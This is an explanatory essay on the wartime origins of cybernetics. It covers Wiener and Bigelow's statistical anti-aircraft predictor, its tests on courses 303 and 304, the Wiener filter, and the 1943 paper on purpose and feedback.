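# The wartime origins of cybernetics: Wiener and Bigelow's anti-aircraft predictor and the 1943 paper on purpose

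## What problem did Wiener and Bigelow set out to solve?

Between 1940 and January 1943, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to build a predictor, a device that computes where a moving aircraft will be when an anti-aircraft shell arrives. The US government paid for the work but never adopted the device. In January 1943 the two men and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a short paper that explained purposeful action in machines and animals as action guided by its own errors. Five years later, in *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) named the wider subject, the whole theory of control and communication, after the Greek word for steersman. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, counts the 1943 paper as central to the founding of the field and traces it to the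 predictor, which he judges "not a success". Engineers had built self-correcting machines since the nineteenth century, but on Pickering's account the decision to extend the idea as far as it would go, to organisms and human intentions, was new.

### Aiming ahead of the aircraft

A gunner who aims straight at an aircraft will miss it, because the aircraft moves while the shell is in flight. Wiener points out that by 1940 aircraft flew at an appreciable fraction of a shell's own speed, so the gunner had to aim at a place the aircraft had not yet reached. Heavy anti-aircraft shells also carried a timed fuze and burst in the air, so the crew had to time the burst as well as aim the gun. Fire control means the methods and machines that aim guns at a target, and the number of seconds a predictor must look ahead is its lead time. Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, put the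 flight of a shell at up to 20 seconds; some of the cases Wiener later worked through ran to about 35.

The simplest prediction takes the aircraft's present position and adds its velocity multiplied by the lead time. If a shell takes 20 seconds to arrive, an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second moves 100 × 20 = 2,000 metres before the burst. If the crew estimates its speed at 102 metres a second, the predictor computes 2,040 metres and the shell bursts 40 metres too far ahead. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report on the project, counted a burst within 40 yards (about 37 metres) as a hit, so a 2 percent error in speed alone is enough to cause a miss. An error of one degree in heading matters nearly as much, since over 2,000 metres it puts the shell some 35 metres to the side.

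Two metres a second is a demanding standard, because the crew measured position repeatedly and the machine had to work out the speed from the changes. If each reading can be *e* metres out, two readings taken *T* seconds apart can give a speed that is wrong by as much as 2*e*/*T*. Over a lead time of *L* seconds, that puts the predicted position off by up to 2*eL*/*T*. With readings that are 10 metres out, one second apart, and a 20-second lead, the shell can miss by 400 metres. The same 10 metres would hardly matter if the aircraft stood still. Wiener says in his report, without the arithmetic, that errors much too small to spoil a shot at the present position can ruin an estimate of the future one.

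The standard remedy was smoothing, which means averaging the readings over time so that errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example, taking the two readings ten seconds apart instead of one cuts the possible miss from 400 metres to 40. An attachment that the United Shoe Machinery Corporation devised for the Army's existing predictor smoothed readings over about three seconds. But if the pilot settled on a new course five seconds ago, half of a ten-second record describes a course the aircraft is no longer flying. Any predictor therefore has to compromise between filtering out the jitter in its readings and responding to a real turn.

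### From telescope to gun

Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, reconstructs one of the existing machines, the T-6 director, from a 1930 Sperry Gyroscope Company technical memorandum. (A director was the complete aiming computer, and the predictor was one stage inside it.) Two men followed the aircraft through separate telescopes, one for its compass direction and the other for its angle above the horizon. A range finder with two telescopes twelve feet apart supplied the altitude. The director turned these measurements into a point on a flat map, derived the aircraft's velocity across the map, and multiplied it by the shell's time of flight to find the future position.

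A second stage handled the ballistics, calculating how to point the gun so that a shell, falling under gravity and pushed by the wind, would pass through that future position. Gunners had looked this up in printed firing tables. Sperry built the tables into cone-shaped metal cams whose height at each point stood for a number. The machine produced the gun's direction, elevation and fuze setting, and could send them to as many as four guns.

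This calculation is circular because the future position depends on the time of flight, which depends on how far away that position is. The T-6 solved this by repeating the calculation. For example, the crew might start with a guess of 20 seconds, which places the aircraft 2,000 metres further on, and the ballistic stage finds that a shell needs 21 seconds to get there. The predictor then uses 21 seconds and 2,100 metres, and the ballistic stage produces a slightly different time. After a few rounds, the assumed and calculated times agree.

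The T-6 assumed that the aircraft held a constant course, speed and altitude. The M4 model of 1939 dropped the assumption of constant altitude to cope with gliding targets, but predictors still customarily assumed straight flight when Wiener began. According to the foreword that the government sponsors attached to Wiener's report, predictors treated flight as straight and smoothed away any deviations.

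The assumption that aircraft would fly straight was reasonable, because an aircraft that weaves takes longer to reach its target and spends longer within range of the guns. Wiener acknowledges this in *Cybernetics*, but adds that pilots have less reason to fly straight once the first shell has burst. The sponsors add in their foreword that if engineers ever perfected a predictor for straight flight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight, and the predictor would lose most of its value.

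A slight turn is enough to make a straight-line prediction miss. A steady sideways acceleration of one metre per second per second, about a tenth of the pull of gravity, carries an aircraft ½ × 1 × 20² = 200 metres off its line in 20 seconds. Wiener hoped to predict curved paths because a pilot cannot turn however he likes. Too sharp a turn would make him faint or break up the aircraft. The controls act with a delay, since they change the acceleration first, then the velocity, and then the position. Wiener also thought that a frightened man tends to fly as he was trained. These limits and habits leave some regularity in a curved path, which a better predictor might exploit.

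Wiener's two accounts of the problem do not quite match. *Cybernetics*, which he wrote after the war, gives most space to the pilot who dodges. His 1942 report deals with large guns firing at long range at aircraft whose pilots are trying to fly straight and level but deviate because of gusts, imperfect machines and their own unsteadiness. The report is the better guide to what he tested, though he notes in it that he had been asked to confine himself to the large guns. He probably began with the broader aim and narrowed it as the work went on.

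### Negative feedback and servomechanisms

The project began with self-correcting machines, such as the household thermostat. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the furnace on when the room falls to 18 and off when it reaches 20. The device responds to the gap between the actual temperature and the chosen one, and its response shrinks the gap. Engineers call this negative feedback. It is "feedback" because the result of the action returns as an input, and "negative" because the correction opposes the error. A furnace on a timer has no feedback, so it will heat a room that is already hot. A thermostat corrects for an open window or a cold night without any information about either.

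Steam engines had the same kind of control much earlier. Mindell describes the governor, a pair of balls that spin with the engine. If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If it runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens. This keeps the engine's speed steady when the load changes.

A servomechanism uses negative feedback to bring a machine to a set position or keep it on a target. Wiener's example is the steering engine of a ship. The helmsman turns a light wheel, and the difference between the wheel's angle and the rudder's opens a steam valve. Steam drives the rudder until the difference disappears and the valve closes. If rough water holds the rudder back, the difference persists, the valve stays open and the engine pushes harder. Servomechanisms were attractive for gunnery because a small signal from a director could swing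 a gun weighing tons.

Feedback can also go wrong. Suppose a gun points 10 degrees away from where it should, and at each step the machine corrects by *k* times the remaining error. The error after each step is (1 − *k*) times the error before it. With *k* = 0.5 the errors run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, and the gun settles. With *k* = 2.5 they run 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. Real machines rarely overcorrect this much, but a delay can have the same effect, because the machine keeps correcting an error that is already gone. Engineers called this swinging back and forth "hunting", and severe hunting makes a servomechanism useless.

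A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct errors after they occur. This method could not solve the gunner's problem by itself, because nobody could steer an anti-aircraft shell of 1940 once it had left the barrel. The gunner had to predict where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Wiener linked feedback and prediction through mathematics. He was interested in designing servomechanisms with the methods of communication engineering, which treat any changing quantity, including an aircraft's position, as a signal made up of slow and fast oscillations. A perfect predictor would be a circuit that shifted its signal forward in time. No real circuit can do that exactly, but Wiener thought one might do it approximately.

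### The people and the contract

Wiener had been a child prodigy, trained by a demanding father. He came to MIT as an instructor and stayed for the rest of his life, as The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* relates. He already had some experience with gunnery, having helped compute firing tables at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in 1918, according to a biographical sketch on The WELL, an online community. Between the wars he worked on electrical networks with the engineer Yuk Wing Lee, but he later admitted that neither of them had properly understood circuits whose output returns as an input.

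He also knew Vannevar Bush, the MIT engineer behind the differential analyzer, a mechanical computer for solving differential equations. Bush now ran the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). UNT Libraries' *The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) Collection* records that President Roosevelt established the committee in June 1940 to coordinate and conduct research for war. That summer Wiener sent Bush a plan for a fast electronic computer, but it did not seem urgent enough to pursue. In September, with German air raids on Britain at their height, he wrote to Bush again to volunteer his services. The historian Peter Galison dates this letter to 20 September. Mindell cites a letter to Bush of 21 September, which may well be the same one.

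The NDRC gave fire control to its section D-2, later Division 7, under Warren Weaver. Weaver was a mathematician who had managed research grants at the Rockefeller Foundation, and he knew little about guns or feedback. He spent the summer and autumn of 1940 visiting people who knew more. Army officers complained to him about the Sperry directors, especially the number of men needed to match one dial to another by hand. Sperry itself had described these men as "manual servo-mechanisms". The T-6 had needed nine men, not counting those at the range finder and the guns. By November the section was ready to award contracts.

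It is uncertain exactly how Wiener came to work on prediction. Masani (1990), in *Bigelow and Anti-Aircraft Fire Control, 1940–1945*, says that in early November Wiener suggested to MIT's servomechanism engineers that a suitable network, fed with an aircraft's positions, might estimate its future ones. Mindell is more cautious. He quotes the diary of Edward Poitras, a member of Weaver's section who met Wiener around 9 November, in which Wiener discusses the design of servomechanisms and shows no interest in prediction. Wiener's own report supports the view that servomechanisms came first. That fall, people asked him about servomechanisms, and he noticed the resemblance to prediction afterwards. If so, at most a few weeks passed between their questions and his interest in prediction.

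Wiener took the idea to Samuel Caldwell, who ran MIT's computing center and had just joined Weaver's section, and they tried it out on the differential analyzer. The first results were encouraging. Caldwell submitted a proposal to the section, which awarded a contract for "General Mathematical Theory of Prediction and Applications" on 1 December 1940. The task was to follow a curve representing an aircraft's path and estimate where the curve would go next. Together with a later contract for writing up the theory, the work cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one percent of what the NDRC spent on fire control.

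The contract called for apparatus as well as theory. Gordon Brown, who led the servomechanism work at MIT, wrote that December that Wiener was an authority on the mathematics but "meagerly informed" about how to turn its answers into working equipment. To help with this, Wiener hired Bigelow, who was born in New Jersey in 1913. Wilkes (2003) recalls in the obituary *Julian Bigelow* that he had studied electrical engineering and mathematics at MIT. After graduating in 1936, Bigelow worked on electronics for Sperry and then IBM. He probably learned nothing about directors at Sperry; Mindell thinks it more likely that he worked on radar. After the war, he became chief engineer of John von Neumann's computer at Princeton on Wiener's recommendation.

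Wiener wrote in his report that Bigelow arrived in "the early winter of 1940". Bigelow was hired after the contract, so he probably started in December 1940, though January 1941 is also possible if Wiener meant the winter that began in 1940. By June 1941 the two men had designed a circuit and were showing it to the engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who were working on their own predictor.

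## How did their predictor work, and why was it dropped?

Wiener first tried to shift a signal forward in time with a chain of electrical stages. He simulated the chain on the differential analyzer and fed it artificial flight paths made of straight segments. On a straight segment, a long chain predicted well. When the path changed direction, the prediction overshot enormously, and Wiener found that the overshoot grew exponentially with the number of stages. A short chain overshot less but only roughly approximated a fixed lead.

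Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a predictor starts from the present position and adds the velocity multiplied by the lead time, then a correction for acceleration, then one for the rate at which the acceleration is changing. Each term improves the prediction of a smooth curve. But if the readings wobble by one metre either way every ten seconds, which is about the period at which Wiener says tracking errors are strongest, each term also adds an error. With a 20-second lead, the velocity term adds a swing of about 13 metres either way, the acceleration term 79 metres, and the next term 331. A sharp corner causes similar errors, because mathematically it contains fast oscillations. Wiener's circuits did not add up terms in this way, but he traced their overshoot to the same cause, an excessive response to high frequencies.

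Making the predictor more accurate on a smooth path therefore made it less stable on a rough one. Mindell reports that Wiener thought this conflict lay "in the order of things" and compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know a particle's position and momentum together. If no circuit could avoid the conflict, Wiener had to find the least harmful compromise, and he needed a way to measure the harm.

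### The statistical method

Wiener judged predictions by their mean square error, the average of the squared distances between predicted and actual positions. Three predictions that miss by 10, 20 and 60 yards have a mean square error of (100 + 400 + 3,600) ÷ 3, or about 1,367 square yards. He rejected the more obvious measure, the number of hits, because it depends on a convention about what counts as a hit and because whole numbers are hard to handle with calculus.

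Wiener admitted that this measure had serious faults. He argued that a burst 100 yards away is as useless as one a mile away, but squaring makes the mile miss count about 300 times as much. Cutting a 20-yard error to 15 yards also lowers the mean square error but gains nothing, since either burst would destroy the aircraft. The sponsors thought he had overstated the first point. According to figures they cited in a footnote for the British 3.7-inch gun, when aiming errors were large, about a fifth of the rounds that did vital damage burst more than 400 feet (133 yards) from the target. Wiener kept the measure because he could find no other that was mathematically workable.

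His predictor was a weighted sum: it multiplied each past position by a weight and added up the results. To find the best weights, Wiener used the autocorrelation of the path, which measures how closely a series of values resembles itself a given time later. For a gap of five seconds, one multiplies each value by the value five seconds later and averages the products. Write *φ*(*t*) for the autocorrelation at a gap of *t* seconds, *L* for the lead time, and *w*(*s*) for the weight on the position *s* seconds ago. The best weights satisfy

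*φ*(*t* + *L*) = ∫₀^∞ *w*(*s*) *φ*(*t* − *s*) d*s*, for every *t* ≥ 0.

The left side is the correlation between the future position and the position *t* seconds ago. The right side is the correlation between the prediction and that same past position. When the two sides agree for every *t*, the remaining error is uncorrelated with everything in the record. If some correlation remained, changing the weights could reduce the error further. This is now called the Wiener–Hopf equation, and as IEEE's *Prediction theory* explains, its solution defines the linear predictor (one whose prediction is a weighted sum) with the smallest mean square error. The integral starts at zero because a predictor can use only present and past data, a restriction that course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe as essential to forecasting.

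If the readings come once a second, the integral becomes a sum. For a record of *n* + 1 readings, the equations are

*w*₀*φ*(*j*) + *w*₁*φ*(*j* − 1) + … + *w*ₙ*φ*(*j* − *n*) = *φ*(*j* + *L*), for *j* = 0, 1, …, *n*.

These are ordinary simultaneous equations, one for each unknown weight. *Linear Prediction for Time Series* (2020), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, presents Wiener's solution in essentially this form and gives a formula for how much of the variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) the best forecast leaves unexplained.

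An example made up for this report shows how much the lead time matters. Suppose a quantity varies around zero, and the correlation between its present and past values shrinks by 5 percent with each second that separates them. For a forecast L seconds ahead, the equations give the best possible weights, which are 0.95ᴸ on the present value and zero on every earlier one. Even so, the forecast leaves a share 1 − 0.95²ᴸ of the variance unexplained, which is about 19 percent at 2 seconds and 87 percent at 20.

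The method works only if the statistics of one flight, or one part of a flight, resemble those of another, and Wiener said that only evidence could settle whether they did. The theory also assumes a very long record, but Mindell points out that a gun crew could track a target for only a few seconds before it needed a prediction.

### The light on the wall

Wiener worked out the theory at a blackboard during 1941 while Bigelow took notes. Bigelow contributed most to the hardware. An aircraft's path unfolds over many seconds, so the circuits had to respond slowly. Ordinary designs used inductors, coils of wire whose unwanted resistance could become too high when the coils were large. Bigelow showed that amplifiers, capacitors and resistors could produce any physically possible response, without coils.

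He also built an apparatus that generated curves resembling flight paths. Clockwork moved a spot of light across the wall of a room, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. Bigelow made this too hard for anyone to do accurately. The operator's control set the speed of the second spot instead of its position, and a mechanism falsified the feel of the control. Wiener explained that the difficulty kept the operator's errors statistically stable from run to run, as the theory required.

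The apparatus converted the distance between the two spots into a voltage. One pen recorder plotted this voltage directly, and a second plotted it after it passed through the predicting circuit. Wiener and Bigelow had set the circuit's constants from the autocorrelation of earlier runs, so comparing the two traces showed how well past behavior predicted new behavior. Wiener reported "a very significant degree of prediction". The operator stood in for a pilot, and Najafi and Galison note that the project's success depended partly on the kind of enemy pilot Wiener imagined.

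In July 1942 the two men demonstrated their predictor to Weaver, Poitras and two other members of the section, Thornton Fry and George Stibitz. Stibitz, who supervised the project, operated the device and later recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". Weaver wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". Mindell dates the light-spot apparatus to the autumn, after this demonstration, but Wiener's report puts it before his consultation with the section in early summer. Stibitz's remark also makes most sense if the machine was predicting the movements of his own hand.

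Weaver's question was fair, because nobody had yet shown that aircraft were as predictable as a person chasing a light. At the end of the summer, the section asked Wiener and Bigelow to study the statistics of real flights before anyone decided whether to build a predictor. They visited military bases and laboratories without an itinerary or authorizations, and Weaver complained that people were telegraphing his office to ask where "these two infants" were. Their most useful stop was Camp Davis in North Carolina, where the Army's Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board gave them the records of two flights, courses 303 and 304.

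### The tests on courses 303 and 304

Course 303 was clearly curved, while 304 was much straighter. The trackers had measured only angles and assumed that the aircraft held a constant altitude, so any climb or dive appeared in the data as a false horizontal movement. Wiener thought this error would matter in designing a real instrument but not in judging whether one was feasible.

In his report of 1 December 1942, Wiener predicted an aircraft's position 20 seconds ahead by adding a weighted sum of its previous ten one-second movements to its present position. He calculated the weights from course 303 alone. To do this, he split the variations in the one-second movements into those with periods longer than about 13.5 seconds, which he attributed mainly to the aircraft, and those with shorter periods, which he attributed mainly to tracking errors.

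He compared this with the memory-point method, which draws a straight line from a remembered past position through the present one and extends it. Call the present position *X*₀ and the position ten seconds ago *X*₋₁₀. The aircraft has moved *X*₀ − *X*₋₁₀ in ten seconds, so on a steady course it will move twice as far in the next 20. The predicted position is

*X*₀ + 2(*X*₀ − *X*₋₁₀) = 3*X*₀ − 2*X*₋₁₀.

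An aircraft that has flown from the 1,000-metre mark to the 2,000-metre mark should therefore reach 3 × 2,000 − 2 × 1,000 = 4,000 metres. This formula is a weighted sum of the last ten movements, each with a weight of 2. Wiener's equations replaced the equal weights with those that gave the smallest mean square error on course 303.

The improvement barely increased the number of hits. On course 303, the statistical method came closer to the aircraft than the other method in 90 of 134 predictions. But when any prediction within 40 yards counted as a hit, it scored only 43 hits to the other method's 41. Most of its gains must have come where both methods hit or both missed. Wiener thought the difference "scarcely enough to justify" new apparatus.

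Course 304 was the fairer test, because Wiener had not used it to calculate the weights. On that course, the memory-point method scored 53 hits to the statistical method's 48 and came closer 57 percent of the time. Over the two flights, it scored 94 hits to the statistical method's 91. Wiener noted that a few very bad points can dominate a method that minimizes squared errors, and that the early part of course 303 contained such points. He planned to repeat the work with better data.

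On 15 January 1943, Wiener wrote to Weaver with further results. He had by then combined the statistics of both flights and dropped the ten-second limit on the record. He compared three versions of the memory-point method devised by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories. In the first, the memory point could stay fixed at the start of the track. In the second, it followed ten seconds behind the aircraft. The third corrected Bode's method statistically.

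The correction used feedback. Once the time of a forecast arrives, the machine can measure the error and subtract it from the next forecast. Wiener called this simple scheme negative feedback and thought he could improve it by using past errors to estimate the next one. He applied the correction only to errors across the aircraft's line of flight. Each test covered about 165 seconds, again with a 40-yard radius for a hit.

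| Method (January 1943) | Hits on course 303 | Hits on course 304 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Memory point fixed at the start | 6 | 35 |
| Memory point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| Bode's method with statistical correction | 23 | 49 |

These figures are not comparable with December's. The ten-second memory point scored 41 hits on course 303 in December and 22 in January, so Wiener must have changed the conditions of the test, though he does not explain how. Within the January test, the statistical correction greatly improved Bode's fixed-point method, but simply letting the memory point move did almost as well on 303 and better on 304. Wiener could easily find statistical methods that slightly improved the score on either flight, but not on both. This suggests that his weights were fitted to the peculiarities of a single flight.

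### Wiener's explanation

Wiener considered three causes in his December report: poor tracking, the restriction to ten seconds of past data, and the aircraft's chance to change its flight pattern while the shell was in the air. He was convinced that the third mattered most, whether or not the pilot changed course deliberately. His evidence was that the two methods produced curves of much the same general shape, differing more in their long swings than in short-term detail. In the January test he removed the ten-second restriction and still gained no clear advantage, which supports his view that the second cause mattered less.

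He went further and concluded that results in the field were already much closer than he had expected to the best that "any imaginable apparatus" could achieve. He wrote that new designs for long-range predictors had reached the point of diminishing returns, and that the effort should go into making predictors simpler to use and faster to produce. His evidence does not quite support so broad a claim. He had found the best weighted sum of past positions by one measure of error, which he thought defective, and had tried it on two flights. A predictor that combined past positions differently, or was designed to maximize hits, might have done better.

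Wiener was almost certain that his method would show an advantage at lead times well below 20 seconds. But at short range it would have to compete with light, rapid-firing guns whose tracer shells let the crew see where they were shooting. An elaborate instrument that was hard to move would be of doubtful value there.

Weaver had also asked Wiener and several Army officers which kinds of curved flight were worth predicting. Wiener replied in January that planes taking deliberate evasive action, especially at 10,000 feet or more, curved too much during the shell's flight for any useful prediction. At very short range prediction might conceivably help, but he doubted that mathematics could match simple devices and "a simply overwhelming weight of metal". Wide, steady turns were more predictable but, according to his military sources, too rare in combat to justify special equipment. That left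 the small deviations of a pilot trying to fly straight, which were large enough to make shells miss. Wiener still thought a better predictor for them would save ammunition.

He did not think two flights were enough to design one. He told Weaver that the next step would be to examine tens and probably hundreds of courses. He hesitated to recommend this during the war, because it might tie up scarce resources and any great improvement would come too late to matter. He did recommend it for the armed services' long-term research.

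### The end of the project

Bigelow had lost confidence earlier. On 10 November 1942 Weaver wrote in his diary that Bigelow saw no practical application for the method in fire control at that time, and doubted that Wiener would bring himself to admit it. According to Mindell, Bigelow had been struck on their tour by how subtle and irregular human operators' performance was. Wiener had been hopeful enough that year to propose a staff of six plus several mathematicians. But three weeks after Weaver's diary entry, he admitted in his report that the method had no practical application in fire control at that time.

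Division 7, which had just replaced section D-2, ended the project in January 1943, and Bigelow moved to a statistical fire-control group at Columbia University. Weaver had told the division that Bode's work on curved flight looked more promising. Mindell finds it odd that the division cancelled such important, inexpensive research. He speculates that Wiener fitted poorly into the committee's culture, or that its members distrusted a left-leaning Jewish professor with a disdain for secrecy, but he acknowledges that the surviving documents confirm neither idea. Wiener had given the division a sufficient reason in his December report, when he told it to expect little from further work on long-range predictors.

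Later writers sometimes credited the theory with more influence on the war than it had. The mathematicians Pesi Masani and Ralph Phillips described an anti-aircraft system like Wiener's and wrote that directors using such principles had "impressive" results in 1942–1944. Mindell replies that the Army and Navy deployed no electrical directors before 1944, and that engineers had designed the M-9 director and the SCR-584 radar well before Wiener produced his result. He accepts that Wiener's ideas may have influenced MIT's Radiation Laboratory, where Phillips worked on them. Even the nearby Servomechanisms Laboratory did not use Wiener's ideas in its designs for most of the war.

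### The Wiener filter

The mathematics outlasted the device. Weaver had given Wiener a separate $2,000 contract to write up the theory, and the NDRC circulated the report to a restricted readership in February 1942 as *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. (A time series is stationary if its statistics stay the same over time.) Its yellow cover and difficult mathematics earned it the nickname "Yellow Peril". According to History of Information's *Norbert Weiner Formulates Communication Theory as a Statistical Problem*, a commercial edition followed in 1949, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, credited the work with the first clear statement of communication theory as a statistical problem.

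Engineers remember the work mainly for the Wiener filter, which separates a signal from noise. Wiener explains in *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory* that prediction led him to this problem. A gunner's readings combine the aircraft's true motion with tracking errors, and the method that finds the best weights for a forecast can also find those for recovering the true motion. The filter is simplest when an engineer has the whole recording and the noise is unrelated to the signal. At each frequency it multiplies the input by *S*/(*S* + *N*), where *S* is the signal's power and *N* is the noise's. It keeps 75 percent of the input's amplitude where the signal has three times the power of the noise, and 25 percent where the noise has three times the power of the signal. A filter that works as the data arrive lacks the future part of the recording, so its design also involves prediction.

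The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had reached the central result first. Wiener says he started independently, about a year after Kolmogorov's first paper on the subject, and he wrote in his 1942 report that he learned of the earlier work only when his own manuscript was well under way. Kolmogorov mainly studied the smallest error that any linear prediction could achieve for values at separate instants. Wiener wanted a procedure for reaching that minimum for quantities that vary continuously, and circuits to carry it out. Both theories required statistics that stay constant over time. The engineer Rudolf Kalman later reformulated the problem and, as IEEE notes, extended optimal prediction to processes whose statistics change.

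## How did the 1943 paper define purpose, and does the definition hold?

While working on the predictor, Wiener and Bigelow came to think that people control their own movements by negative feedback. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener gives the example of picking up a pencil. The gap between hand and pencil guides the movement, shrinking at every stage, and the person does not command each muscle in turn. If they were right, human movement should sometimes fail in the way overcorrecting machines do.

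Rosenblueth worked at Harvard Medical School, and Wiener attended his dinner discussions on scientific method. Wiener and Bigelow asked him whether any illness made patients overshoot when they reached for something and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. In Wiener's account, which Nahas (2025) quotes in *Organisms as Agents*, Rosenblueth immediately said that there was such a condition, called purpose tremor, and that it often went with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

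In May 1942 Rosenblueth presented the three men's developing ideas about goals and feedback at a small New York meeting on inhibition in the nervous system. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, sponsored the meeting. The anthropologist Margaret Mead attended and later called the resulting article "the first great paper on cybernetics", as Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact* recounts. The article ran to seven pages in the journal *Philosophy of Science*.

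### The classification

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed a "behavioristic" study of any object, which considers only its inputs and outputs and leaves out what it consists of and how it works inside. An output is a change that the object produces in its surroundings, and an input is an outside event that changes the object. They defined behavior as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. This definition covers even a falling leaf, so they narrowed it through a series of divisions.

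"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first distinguishes active from passive behavior by the source of energy. In active behavior, the object supplies the energy for its output. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it only steers using energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into random and purposeful. Behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its behavior is not purposeful because its movement leads to no specific final condition. Roulette wheels also lack a specific final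 condition, which their designers deliberately avoid. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so reaching a goal isn't part of how the gun itself works.

Some purposeful behavior uses feedback and some does not. A machine that homes in on a moving light continuously receives signals from the light and adjusts its path. A snake striking at a frog probably cannot adjust, because the strike ends before nerve impulses could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Rosenblueth and his co-authors reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback. They excluded positive feedback because it adds to a signal without correcting it. This happens in an amplifier that returns part of its output with the same sign as the input.

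Finally, feedback behavior may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, but a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. A bloodhound following a trail does not predict, because the scent gives it information about distance but not about movement over time. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a second-order prediction, of the target's path and the stone's, and shooting with a bow or a sling takes a higher order. By this count, an anti-aircraft gunner needs at least second-order prediction. Rosenblueth and colleagues offered no experiments to support their view that rats and dogs probably could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates them from humans.

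The last two divisions do not fit together well. The paper treats prediction only as a subdivision of feedback behavior. But one of its examples of behavior without feedback is a frog striking at a fly, and to catch a moving fly, the frog has to strike where the fly will be. The stone raises the same difficulty, since nothing corrects it after it leaves the hand. The three men admitted that their divisions were arbitrary and that many others were possible. They preferred this scheme partly because it applied equally to machines and living things.

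Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that machines and organisms differed inside. A human eye, they noted, has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at once, while a television receiver of the time built up its picture one point at a time, at about 20 million points a second. An engineer of 1943 who wanted a robot that behaved like an animal would have used metal and vacuum tubes, and its learning and memory would have been rudimentary. But they knew of no difference in kind between machines and organisms that would require separate methods for studying their behavior.

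### The glass of water

Continuous feedback works well when the goal moves, but it can also make behavior very clumsy. The machine may hunt, swinging back and forth past its target, though it can overshoot and still settle. If it starts 10 units off target and corrects by 1.5 times the error, it overshoots every time, but its errors shrink from 10 to −5 to 2.5 and continue toward zero. If it corrects by 2.2 times the error, its errors go from 10 to −12 to 14.4 and keep growing. In this simple model, the swings grow only if the correction is more than twice the error.

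Rosenblueth and colleagues described the fault in engineering terms. Without enough damping (whatever makes a swing die away), negative feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies of oscillation. This can happen when corrections arrive late. For example, a hand might swing from left to right and back once a second, with each correction arriving half a second late. A command to push right, issued when the hand is too far left, then takes effect when the hand is too far right and pushes it further.

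A patient with cerebellar disease shows no obvious disturbance at rest. When asked to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, he makes swinging movements that grow larger as the glass approaches, until the water spills. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow found the likeness to an undamped machine so vivid that they ventured to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

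This was a reasonable hypothesis, but they reported no measurements from patients, and it is impossible to tell from a tremor alone which part of a feedback loop has failed, because the corrections might be too strong or too late. Wiener later wrote that he and Rosenblueth had seen the paper only as a program for a large body of experiments.

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener added a second disorder, tabes dorsalis, in which syphilis destroys the pathways that carry sensation from the limbs to the brain. The patient can move his legs but has to watch them to walk, because sight partly replaces the missing feedback, and he falls if blindfolded. The two disorders together are stronger evidence that movement depends on feedback than the tremor alone, though they don't establish the cerebellum's exact role.

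### Purpose without final causes

Teleology, the explanation of things by their goals, had a poor reputation among scientists in 1943. Rosenblueth and colleagues blamed the old idea of a final cause, which seemed to require a later event to produce an earlier one. Their definition avoids this. A homing torpedo turns left because a signal reaching it now indicates that the ship lies to the left. The later explosion does not cause the turn, and it never happens if the torpedo misses. The torpedo is controlled by the present difference between its state and the state that an observer interprets as its goal.

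The definition also removes the supposed conflict between purpose and determinism, the view that earlier conditions fix everything that happens later. A torpedo can obey physical laws at every moment and still use its errors to correct its course. Teleological behavior contrasts with behavior that lacks feedback, and both kinds can be fully determined.

They then claimed that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, takes the paper to mean that present causes have present effects in a circle, as when a valve lets water into a tank and the rising water closes the valve. This describes feedback well, but the paper never mentions circular causes. Nahas points out that the claim covers all purposeful behavior, including the snake's strike, which involves no such circle. He thinks the three men more likely meant that causes belong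 to the study of an object's internal workings and purposes to the study of its behavior. That fits their closing sentence, which contrasts behavior with "functional relationships". If Nahas is right, they were offering a way to recognize and classify purpose, and explaining it much less than later readers assumed.

### Trouble inside the definition

The paper contains an apparent contradiction. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but in the same paragraph they introduced purposeful behavior without feedback. In *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch treated "purposeful" and "teleological" as the same thing, controlled by negative feedback. That removes the contradiction, but it means the snake's behavior no longer counts as purposeful.

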